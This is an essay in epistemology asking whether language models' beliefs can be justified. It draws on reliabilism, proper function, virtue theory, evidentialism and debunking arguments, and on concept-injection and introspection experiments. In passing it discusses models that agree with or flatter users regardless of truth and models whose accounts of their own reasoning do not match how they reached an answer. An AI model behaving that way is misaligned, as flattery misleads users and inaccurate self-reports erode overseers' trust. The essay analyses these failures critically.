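BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who comes to believe, correctly but without any evidence, that the President is in New York. Under Goldman's two rules the belief seems justified, which strikes many people as wrong. Keith Lehrer gives a similar case in which the process is artificial. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that accurately measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. Truetemp doesn't know why he keeps having these thoughts, and he never checks them. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature,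 because Truetemp has no idea that his information is correct.

Goldman later answered such cases with a theory about how people judge justification. On this theory, people keep something like mental lists of the processes they have found reliable and unreliable, and they judge a new case by its resemblance to items on the lists. Norman's power sounds like telepathy, so they call his belief unjustified even when they hear that the power works. The theory probably describes our reactions well. But if Norman's power really is reliable, the theory gives us some reason to distrust those reactions, and it doesn't settle whether he is justified.

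Lyons instead adds a condition for beliefs that don't come from inference. Such a belief must come from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, and the believer must be unable to follow the system's workings by introspection. Sight meets this condition, but Norman's and Truetemp's powers don't seem to, because Norman's has no apparent origin and Truetemp's came from a surgeon.

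A model that recalls a fact resembles Norman in some respects, since it may answer correctly without being able to say where the answer came from. The woman who remembers Canberra can't give a source either, though, and few people would compare her to a clairvoyant. The model's recall also developed through long exposure to text, within a structure that its developers fixed in advance. That history is much closer to what Lyons asks for than a power that arrived overnight, though a sceptic could fairly ask whether a designed architecture resembles an innate constraint.

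The evidence available to a model makes a bigger difference. Norman has no evidence for or against his power, whereas a model's training text may well contain a lot about the errors of language models. That makes the model more like Jones, in another of Goldman's examples. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are invented. His memories are accurate and come from a reliable process, but it seems wrong for him to keep relying on them. Similarly, a model that has learned that chatbots often invent references has a reason to doubt the next reference it recalls. This could be true even if the warnings were about older models and its own recall is excellent.

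Goldman added a condition to deal with Jones. A belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available and using it as well would have led her not to hold the belief. Thinking through what his parents said would have led Jones to stop trusting his memories. For a reasoning model, written working is often an available process. If the early-verdict model calls 397 composite when it could have searched for factors, the search would have overturned the verdict, so the belief is unjustified. With 391, the search would have confirmed the verdict, so the condition doesn't make the belief unjustified. Goldman doesn't require believers to gather new evidence, so presumably a model need not search the internet, but he admits that "available" is vague.

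A model can't easily establish its own reliability by checking itself. In a case from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. She looks at it, concludes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A model that answers a thousand questions from memory and then marks them from the same memory does much the same. If the gauge is accurate, each step seems to be justified under simple reliabilism, even though the exercise could never have revealed a fault. One proposed remedy rules out investigations that couldn't in principle count against the hypothesis. A model could still check recalled factors by multiplying them under that rule, because the product might differ from the original number.

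### Believers in a deceptive world

The new evil demon problem is the opposite objection, that reliability isn't necessary for justification. In the thought experiment, people have experiences exactly like ours, but the experiences come from a demon who makes nearly all their beliefs about the world false. The victims' beliefs seem as justified as ours, although their perception is thoroughly unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* contrasts this with Descartes's older problem of how we could know that we aren't in their position.

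A similar case is easy to set up for a model. Two copies of one network receive identical lab reports and conclude that the patients are anaemic. One copy runs in a hospital, while testers send the other only reports about patients who don't exist. The computations match exactly, so it seems odd to say that only the hospital's copy reasons well.

Reliabilists have several replies. Some judge reliability by how a process performs in our world, or in normal conditions, rather than in the demon's world. Ernest Sosa and Comesaña distinguish the two standards, so the victims' beliefs can be justified by one but not the other. Others deny that the victims are justified but give them some credit. Lyons notes that their reasoning is still conditionally reliable, and other philosophers call their beliefs blameless. Conditional reliability fits the two copies especially well, because their reasoning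 is equally good and only the truth of the reports differs. Normal conditions are harder to define for a model. The developers' intended use is one candidate, but people use the same network in ways its developers never thought of.

Goldman raises a different difficulty by imagining a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. Similarly, suppose a company gives the agreeing model only to number theorists, who are almost never wrong about primes. "Believe whatever the user says" becomes a very reliable process, though the model would have agreed just as readily with a child. Goldman considers ignoring environments that someone has arranged to fit the beliefs, or accepting that wishful thinking would justify beliefs in the demon's world, but he admits he is unsure. Restricting the model to experts seems to give its users a good reason to trust it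 without making the model any better at forming beliefs.

### Proper function

Alvin Plantinga argues that a process that forms beliefs must be reliable and must also work as it was designed to. His theory concerns warrant, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, but Michael Bergmann has used a similar idea for justification. In Plantinga's view, a belief has warrant if the faculties that produced it are working properly, in the kind of environment they were made for, according to a design plan that aims at true beliefs and is good at achieving them. He imagines a brain lesion that causes various absurd beliefs, along with the belief that one has a brain lesion. That last belief is bound to be true when the lesion causes it, but it lacks warrant because it results from damage.

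On this theory, Norman's belief lacks warrant if his power is an accident. Truetemp's case is less clear, because the surgeon designed the device to give true readings. A defender of the theory can say that the device isn't part of Truetemp's own design plan, but it is hard to see why a later addition couldn't become part of that plan, as a replacement lens in the eye presumably does.

People dispute what "design" means for human beings. Plantinga argues that the idea makes most sense if God designed us, while others, such as Peter Graham, explain the functions of our faculties by the history that shaped them. Having literal designers does not clearly help language models under the theory, because their developers chose the architecture and the training but usually wrote no procedure for factoring. If a model has a plan for factoring, training produced it, much as natural selection is supposed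 to have produced ours.

Warrant also depends on what the relevant part of the system is for. Plantinga allows different parts of one design to have different aims. For example, a sick person's unfounded optimism may help her recover, in which case it works properly without aiming at truth. If training rewarded a model for correct answers to arithmetic problems, a factoring skill that developed in response has a good claim to be aimed at truth. A tendency to agree with users doesn't have that claim if it developed because people rated agreement highly, even when the users are experts who are usually right. So a designed system could have warranted beliefs about the factors of 391 and unwarranted ones about the merits of a user's poem.

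Sosa argues against Plantinga that a believer's history shouldn't matter so much. He borrows Davidson's example of the Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. The Swampman has no design plan, but it would see and reason as well as the original. A machine version would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the factoring model's weights exactly. It would find the factors of 391 in the same way, and it is hard to believe that only the trained model could be justified in its conclusion.

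### Virtue reliabilism

Sosa's own theory replaces the design plan with competence. A competence is a believer's stable disposition to get things right on some range of questions under suitable conditions. Sosa compares belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate because of the archer's skill or because a gust of wind corrected a bad aim. A belief is knowledge, of the basic kind, when it is true because of the believer's competence. A skilful shot can also miss, and Sosa uses this to answer the evil demon problem. The demon's victims form their beliefs competently, but in conditions where competence doesn't lead to truth.

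The factoring model does well by this standard. It is right about 391 because it can find factors, and the same ability gives the right answer about 397. The early-verdict model's crude rule isn't much of a competence, and its success with 391 depended a good deal on which number the user happened to choose.

Sosa also distinguishes a believer's skill from her condition and her surroundings. A good driver may be drunk, or the road may be icy. These distinctions don't remove the generality problem, because someone still has to decide which questions a competence covers. The invented model might be competent at factoring only when it writes out the multiplication. But the distinctions do suggest a test in which researchers vary the number to be factored, the wording of the question, the space for written working and the user's stated opinion, and see when the model stops answering correctly.

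On this theory, a system can deserve credit for a correct answer even though engineers designed it, just as a pupil who learned long division from a good teacher gets the right answer through her own competence. The Truetemp case raises a better question, whether the competence belongs to the believer. His readings come from a device that works independently of everything else he thinks and knows. The factoring model doesn't rely on a separate device unless it passes the number to a calculator, but its ability could still be isolated in a similar way if it found the factors of 391 and then called the number prime in the next paragraph.

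Sosa reserves the term "reflective knowledge" for cases in which the believer also has a well-founded view of her own competence and of how it led to the belief. The factoring model could find the factors of every number below a million without having such a view.

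## What a model's evidence is, and whether it must have access to it

A doctor reads that a patient's haemoglobin is very low and concludes that the patient is anaemic. If asked what justified her conclusion, she would point to the lab result and probably wouldn't mention her success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman built a theory called evidentialism on this idea in 1985. According to evidentialism, a person is justified in believing a claim at a given time if and only if believing it fits the evidence she has at that time. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she should suspend judgment.

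That is a theory of propositional justification. For doxastic justification, Conee and Feldman also require the person to base her belief on evidence that supports it, and the belief to fit any wider body of evidence she has. Suppose a user gives a model the lab report and then a note saying that the lab mixed up two samples. If the model concludes from the report alone that the patient is anaemic, it has based its belief on supporting evidence. The belief is still unjustified, because the report and the note together don't support it.

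### What a model could have as evidence

The most obvious candidate for a model's evidence is the text of the conversation. Conee and Feldman count only mental states as a person's ultimate evidence, so a report in a drawer gives a doctor no evidence until she reads it. The counterpart in a model would be the state the network enters when it processes the report. A model can lose this evidence, since many chat systems drop or summarise the oldest part of a long conversation. If the model repeats a diagnosis based on the report after the report has gone, the diagnosis needs other support.

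Retrieved documents and tool results also reach the network as text, but they support its conclusions less directly. If a calculator program returns 23 for 391 ÷ 17, the model's immediate evidence is that the program returned 23. Whether the model also needs grounds for trusting calculators is disputed, because some philosophers think we may trust a source until we have a reason not to.

Information stored in the weights is harder to classify. Feldman has defended a narrow view on which a person's evidence at a given time is only what she is thinking of then. On this view, a model with 17 × 23 = 391 stored in its weights doesn't have that fact as evidence until the network uses it. A wide view would count everything stored. A model trained on a large part of the internet would then have evidence for and against almost any claim, and we could rarely say which beliefs fitted all of it. The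 narrow view seems more workable for models, though it makes their evidence change from one token to the next.

All of these cases involve activations, but that doesn't make the activations evidence. When the factoring model uses the fact that 17 × 23 = 391, its evidence is that fact, or its grasp of it, and the grasp consists of activations. Likewise, a person's evidence that it is raining isn't the firing of her neurons. Activations would themselves be evidence mainly for claims about the model, such as that it is unsure of an answer, and only if the model could detect them.

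### Beliefs that have outlived their evidence

Alvin Goldman objected to internalism with a case of forgotten evidence. A woman read in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it, but she has forgotten the article and has no other evidence about broccoli. Her belief seems justified, although the evidence that produced it is no longer in her mind.

Conee and Feldman reply that she has other evidence in her conscious feeling of remembering and her good reason to think that her memory is generally accurate. On this view, if she had read the same claim in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that too, her belief would be equally justified, because her present evidence would be the same. Goldman considers this consequence a mistake, but Conee and Feldman accept it and say that the two cases differ in whether she knows.

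A language model is in her position with most of what it learned in pretraining. Training adjusts the weights without recording the source of each change, so a model may be unable to tell whether a claim came from an encyclopedia or a tabloid. It could still have general evidence about its accuracy, for example if the prompt included its test results on similar questions. A feeling of remembering would require consciousness. The nearest substitute is an internal signal of how familiar a claim is, and such signals can mislead even people. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing that people's judgments about their own memory can rest on familiarity rather than the memory itself.

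### How two older models responded to evidence

Evidentialists care about whether a model's confidence changes appropriately when its evidence changes. *From Evidence to Belief* tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. The researchers took questions that came with supporting passages, altered the passages, and asked the models for an answer and a level of confidence. They compared the results with norms from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. For a hypothesis $H$, evidence $E$ and background information $\theta$, evidence that confirms the hypothesis should raise its probability:

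$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$$

Evidence against the hypothesis should lower its probability, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions and 200 arithmetic problems were as follows:

| Passage supplied | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73.0% | 0.92 | 24.0% |
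| Good evidence | 0.99 | 91.5% | 0.99 | 97.0% |
| About half of the good evidence | 0.95 | 82.0% | 0.96 | 77.4% |
| Good evidence with false sentences added | 0.98 | 90.5% | 0.96 | 96.0% |
| A right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 0.90 | 88.0% | 0.83 | 54.0% |
| Evidence for a different question | 0.86 | 70.0% | 0.89 | 19.5% |
| False sentences in place of the good evidence | 0.88 | 67.5% | 0.88 | 16.5% |

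GPT-4o was badly overconfident about arithmetic when it lacked good evidence. Without a passage, its stated confidence was 92%, but it got only 24% of the answers right. The gap between confidence and accuracy was slightly wider when the passage was meant for a different question, and widest when the passage contained false sentences. GPT-4o's high confidence was appropriate when it had good evidence, which for arithmetic was a worked explanation.

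The results for false evidence are harder to interpret because the researchers recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, while the norms concern confidence in one fixed hypothesis. A reader whose only evidence is a misleading passage ought to become more confident of a false answer. The drop in accuracy therefore isn't in itself a sign of irrationality, and it's unclear whether a drop in confidence indicates rationality.

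Irrelevant passages give better evidence of a fault. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the science questions fell from 67% to 53% when its prompt included a passage meant for another question, and its average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The effect was smaller when the passage came from an entirely different field. Perhaps the models treated a passage on a similar topic as relevant because it came with the question. A person might make the same assumption and begin to doubt that she had understood the question, but the passage shouldn't make her forget the answer.

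In another test, the models generally reported more confidence when a passage cited a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, as an evidentialist would want, but their answers were sometimes less accurate with the reputable source. *From Evidence to Belief* suggests that such failures could mean language models don't have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense. That conclusion is too general. The study didn't test people, who also depart from Bayesian norms, and a believer who mishandles irrelevant evidence on one question may respond properly to good evidence on another.

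### Mental states, reflection and conscious seemings

Internalists disagree about what puts a reason inside the believer's perspective. Conee and Feldman require only that it be a mental state, even if the believer couldn't describe it. Many mental states aren't conscious at the time. For example, a woman who is asleep still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. So a model without consciousness could meet this requirement if some of its states play the role of beliefs well enough to be mental. It couldn't meet the requirement on the strict view that only conscious beings can have mental states.

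Other internalists also require access, which means the believer must be able to become aware of her reasons by reflecting. A model can often meet a simple version of this requirement. If it calls a patient anaemic because of a report in the prompt, it can quote the report. The requirement is harder to meet when the reason is an internal state, and experiments on models' reports about themselves are relevant to that case.

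Critics say an access requirement excludes too many believers. A three-year-old who sees the cat on the sofa is surely justified in believing that it is there, although she can't reflect on her visual experience or say why it supports her belief. The same goes for a dog that smells food. A defender could require only that the reason be available to the believer, even if she lacks the concepts to describe it, but that is close to Conee and Feldman's requirement.

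The regress objection is that access to reasons requires further reasons. Michael Bergmann presents it as part of a dilemma. Suppose that being aware of a reason includes judging that it supports the belief. That judgment should be justified too, so the believer needs a second reason, a further judgment that the second reason is a good one, and so on without end. If awareness doesn't include such a judgment, the believer could be aware of her reason without seeing its relevance. Her belief would then be as accidental from her own point of view as that of BonJour's clairvoyant, whose case is supposed to show why access matters. Requiring only the ability to make each judgment doesn't help much, because the judgments would eventually become too complicated for anyone to make. They would also become too complicated for a model, even one that could write much longer chains of judgments than a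 person.

Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism avoids the regress. He holds that if it seems to someone that $p$, she thereby has at least some justification for believing $p$, as long as she has no defeaters. Seemings are different from beliefs, since two lines in a familiar illusion still seem unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. The child needs no opinion about her seemings, because it is enough that there seems to be a cat on the sofa.

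Huemer thinks of seemings as conscious experiences, so under his theory a model without consciousness would have none to justify its beliefs. One could try to define a functional substitute as a state that represents a claim as true, inclines the system to believe it, and can persist after the system learns that the claim is false. But Huemer's principle is plausible largely because it would be strange for someone to reject how things appear to her without a reason. The principle is much less plausible for a state that merely inclines a system to believe something.

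The substitute would also be very permissive. Peter Markie describes a prospector to whom a pebble seems to be gold only because he wants it to be. Huemer's principle appears to give the prospector some justification for believing it is gold, but many philosophers think he has none. The agreeing model would be in a similar position if a user's insistence produced a state in which 391 "seemed" prime.

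### Injecting a thought and asking about it

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has access to its internal states. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it could produce similar descriptions without detecting its own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known state into the network and tested whether the model reported it.

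He asked Anthropic's Claude models to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", recorded the activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents dust. Then he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to say yes before it mentioned the concept, name the concept correctly, and stay coherent. The order matters because a model that had just written about dust for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

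Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released model claimed to detect a thought. When Lindsey asked other questions whose answer was no, the injected patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. In one failed trial, he injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even on successful trials, it described details that he couldn't verify, such as how intense the thought was.

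Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the effect in smaller open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. The three studies used different settings and scoring, so their figures are only roughly comparable:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
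|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same model with its refusal behaviour suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| The same model before posttraining | About 40% | – | 42.3% |

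Before posttraining, Gemma reported detecting a thought about equally often whether or not there was one, so its 40% rate is not evidence that it could detect thoughts. Tests on another model, OLMo, traced the ability to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Posttraining also seems to hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate almost sixfold, but also caused some false alarms.

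When the two large models noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, their guesses depended little on what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. If so, a correct name could come from the injection itself, because adding the pattern for dust makes any model more likely to talk about dust.

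### Whether these reports show introspection

A model might say that it detects an injected thought only because the injection makes it more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias accounted for the whole effect in the small models it tested. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards yes, but under one setting Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so the bias explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

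In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected pattern instead of answering yes or no. They injected the pattern at one of ten marked words, or at none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". Three small open models found the right word on 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials on average. Results varied considerably, however. When the labels were digits in random order, the Llama model wrongly named a word on 87% of the trials without an injection. The researchers had also selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Still, it is hard to explain by agreeableness alone how the models could locate an injection.

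Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but doubt that models detect them as changes to their own states. They added trials with no injection but with a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought there too. Even when given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two interventions apart. That is what one would expect if they were reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues compare such a model to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The program would be accurate, but it wouldn't represent the state as its own.

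Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. The dispute matters less for justification than for self-awareness. A woman who feels light-headed has some reason to distrust her judgment even if she can't tell whether the cause is wine or altitude. A model that detects something odd in its processing could likewise have a defeater for its next answer, even if it can't identify the cause.

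Models seem to retain some information about the content of an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the model had to pick the concept's number from a freshly shuffled list. Under some prompts, its answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. A bias toward saying the concept's name couldn't explain this, because the right answer was a digit. The paper suggests only that the injected representation persists and later processing uses it.

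A state can also affect a model without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it in the activations. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

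### States that a model can put into words

Injection is artificial, so one would also like to know which of a model's ordinary states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that dispose a model to say particular words, now or later. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which computes how a small change in activations at one layer affects the final layer:

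$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activations at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average is over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a model's activations by $J_\ell$ and then scoring words in the usual way gives a list of the words those activations tend to make the model output. We average over many texts because activations might lead to a word in one context by accident.

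The states the lens picks out do more than prepare speech. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French", the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. So the network had the evidence about the language in two forms, and only one of them guided its explicit judgments. What evidence the model has may therefore depend on which of its activities we are trying to justify.

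In another case, the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" even though the model didn't necessarily mention any suspicion. If such a model believed the results, an evidentialist could say that its belief didn't fit its total evidence, because it had registered a reason for doubt that it could have reported but didn't use.

Reportable states are a small part of the network's activity, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, according to Dehaene and colleagues. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says its model could still recall simple facts and use correct grammar when they stopped it from using these states, but lost its more complex reasoning. A model would therefore most easily meet an access requirement for conclusions it reaches by silent reasoning in several steps. If it just recalls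 that 391 is not prime, there may be no reportable intermediate step.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and a model's disposition to say a word is not the same as a disposition to report its own state accurately. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

### Access to a state and access to a reason

Perfect access to its own states would not be enough for a model to identify which of them produced its answer. Suppose a user says that 391 is not prime, the model also represents the fact that 17 × 23 = 391, and it answers that 391 is not prime. The model might be able to report both the user's claim and the factorization, but to report its reason, it would also need information about which one its answer depended on. A list of its states doesn't contain that information. Turri's butcher could likewise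 be aware of both the scale's reading and his own estimate, and be wrong about which one his belief was based on.

Another of Lindsey's experiments illustrates the difference. He made it look as though Claude had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said the word was an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the answer. Its report therefore depended on an earlier internal state, which is a real form of access. But Lindsey had written the word himself, so Claude had detected a state that matched the word and mistaken it for the cause.

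Models also make mistakes like this without interference. Dehaene and colleagues cite an earlier finding by the same group at Anthropic that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. People make such mistakes too, as the experiments on stockings and choice blindness showed.

Other research asked whether models can detect how they weigh stored knowledge against the text in their prompt. For example, a prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, while the model has learned that it is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each answer inside the network and found that models could learn from examples to predict these measurements. The researchers interpreted this as introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the network's initial encodings of the two names, such as "France"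 and "Rome". The classifier correctly predicted the strength of the stored answer in Gemma 3 27B 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The model may therefore have relied on something about the names, such as how common they are, without detecting how it had weighed the evidence.

These failures count against a model under the strictest access requirement, which is that a believer must know what her belief is based on. Few internalists need to insist on that. A more common requirement is that she have access to the evidence itself, and a model has that access when a lab report is in its prompt or when it has written the factors of 391 in its working. Tests of faithfulness address whether its belief is based on that evidence, and they don't depend on what the model believes about itself.

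### The claim that models have no justification

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that language models lack truth, belief and justification, the three parts of the traditional analysis of knowledge. They hold that models don't justify anything "in any conscious or reasoned way", and that treating a model as a knower is a category mistake. In their view, chain of thought shows how a model formed an answer but not why it chose the answer or whether the answer is correct. They make the same objection to other ways of explaining a model's output and to checking its claims against trusted sources. Such checking, they say, isn't the same as having rational grounds.

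"Conscious" and "reasoned" are different requirements. If justification requires conscious reasons, a model without consciousness has no justification, however well it reasons. That would follow from the strict view of mental states, but Krzanowski and Lipińska don't argue for that view against the alternatives. They also acknowledge that philosophers don't agree on a definition of justification.

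Whether a model's answers are reasoned is partly an empirical question. When a model calculates, the process that produces its answer can also be its reason for giving it. If the factoring model rejects 391 because its working produced 17 × 23, a description of that process includes a good reason for the rejection. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that most of the steps one small model wrote affected its answers, at least on chains of lookups. Krzanowski and Lipińska point out that the inner workings of models are largely opaque. That limits what we can know about a model's reasons, but it doesn't show that the model has none, since the workings of brains are opaque too.

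One objection is that a model learns from a mixture of truths, errors and lies, so it would need an external standard to select the right view. This is more persuasive for stored information, since a model that merely repeats the most common claim in its training text has poor evidence for it. The objection is weaker for a sum the model can check or a lab report in the prompt. It also doesn't apply to the truth of what a model writes. "391 is not prime" is true whoever writes it, so a model can't fail the truth condition by lacking some mental capacity.

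Krzanowski and Lipińska grant that reliabilism could allow machines to have knowledge, but they leave it outside the scope of their paper. Their conclusion therefore doesn't count against Goldman's reliabilism, or against forms of evidentialism that allow a state without consciousness to be evidence.

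## Whether the way a model was trained undermines its beliefs

People sometimes dismiss a model's statement by saying that the model made it only because it was trained to. They also say such things about each other, for example that someone is a liberal only because her parents were. Such remarks are meant to show that a belief is unjustified, but they can mean three different things.

Saying that a model believes something because of its training may mean only that training caused the belief. That isn't a criticism, because a cause can work by supplying a reason, a point made in the debate about physical causes. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a ground for it. Similarly, if the factoring model learned in training to divide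 by small primes, training caused its belief about 391 by giving it a way to find the factors.

The remark may instead mean that whatever produced the belief had nothing to do with whether it was true. If raters rewarded a model for praising every business plan it read, its praise is no reason to invest. Or the remark may mean that different training would have produced a different belief. That doesn't show that the training ignored the truth, though people often assume it does.

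### Believing otherwise after a different education

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth also depends on the facts. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

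In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's story to ask when the origin of a belief should worry the believer. She defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that influenced someone's belief but has no bearing on whether that belief is true. Being born in San Francisco may be an irrelevant influence on Elise's views about gay rights, but it is relevant to a friend's belief about where Elise was born.

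Every belief reflects some irrelevant influence, so if such influences always removed justification, nobody would be justified in believing anything. The same would follow if a belief were unjustified whenever a different history would have led to a different belief. A pupil who learned from a good teacher that 391 is not prime might believe the opposite if a prankster had taught the class, and a model would call 391 prime if someone had inserted that claim into its training text often enough. Neither possibility shows a fault in the teaching or training that actually took place.

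The way a model was trained can undermine its beliefs even if no realistic alternative would have given it different ones. If a dictator brainwashed everybody, there might be no realistic alternative in which a particular citizen believed something else, but her belief would still be suspect. Likewise, if every practical way of training a model made it flatter its users, that would not make its flattery any more reliable.

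Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine. Another response to the worry is that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, so Oxford and Harvard graduates could both be rational. But an influence can also make people break their own standards. For example, a model might accept that it should judge all studies by the same criteria and still apply them less strictly to studies its user likes.

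White suspects that Cohen is really worried about disagreement, because intelligent people at Harvard reject what he accepts. But a belief can have a bad origin even when nobody disagrees, as the case of the dictator shows. If someone checks one model's answer by asking several others, and all of them learned from similar text and ratings, their agreement may come from a shared fault.

### Possible error and probable error

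Vavova illustrates her view with an experiment on pet therapy. You watch a short video, read data that seem to show pets relieve the suffering of ill elderly people, and get your grandmother a puppy. Then you learn that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that made them find the data convincing. The experimenters won't say which half you were in. You can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky not to be in the half that saw the cues.

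The experimenter could also have been a victim of hidden cues, as anyone could, but she has no evidence that she was, whereas there is a 50% chance that you were. So an irrelevant influence matters when it makes error probable rather than merely possible. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" here includes being unreliable or irrational as well as wrong. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

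A stricter principle would require people to revise a belief unless they had good independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. That would lead to scepticism about almost everything, since no one can show from a neutral starting point that she isn't a brain in a vat. The objection to models often relies on this stricter principle without stating it. Someone asks how a model could know that its training was any good, and treats the lack of an answer as a reason to reject everything the model believes, though few people could meet the same standard.

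Under the weaker principle, whether Cohen could keep his opinion depends on what he knew about the two universities. He thought they were equally good at training philosophers. Since their graduates' opinions varied with the university they had attended, and both opinions couldn't be right, he had some reason to think that his own education had misled him. He could have kept his opinion if he had known, say, that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was so charismatic that students adopted his views uncritically, and that nobody at Oxford had this effect.

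Models can be in Cohen's situation too. Suppose two companies train models on similar text by similar methods, and the models disagree about whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol. If either model learns of the disagreement and has no reason to think its own training was better, it should become less confident. It could reasonably remain confident if it learned that its developers had checked its medical answers against clinical trials and the other company hadn't, but it couldn't reasonably use its own answer about the drug as evidence that its training was better.

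### Plantinga's argument about evolution

Alvin Plantinga thinks that some people have a reason to doubt everything they believe. He directs his argument at those who accept both evolution and naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines the argument in roughly these steps:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that one's faculties for forming beliefs are reliable is low, or else nobody can estimate it.
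2. This gives anyone who accepts both a defeater for the belief that her own faculties are reliable.
3. Nothing defeats that defeater.
4. She therefore has a defeater for all her other beliefs, including naturalism.

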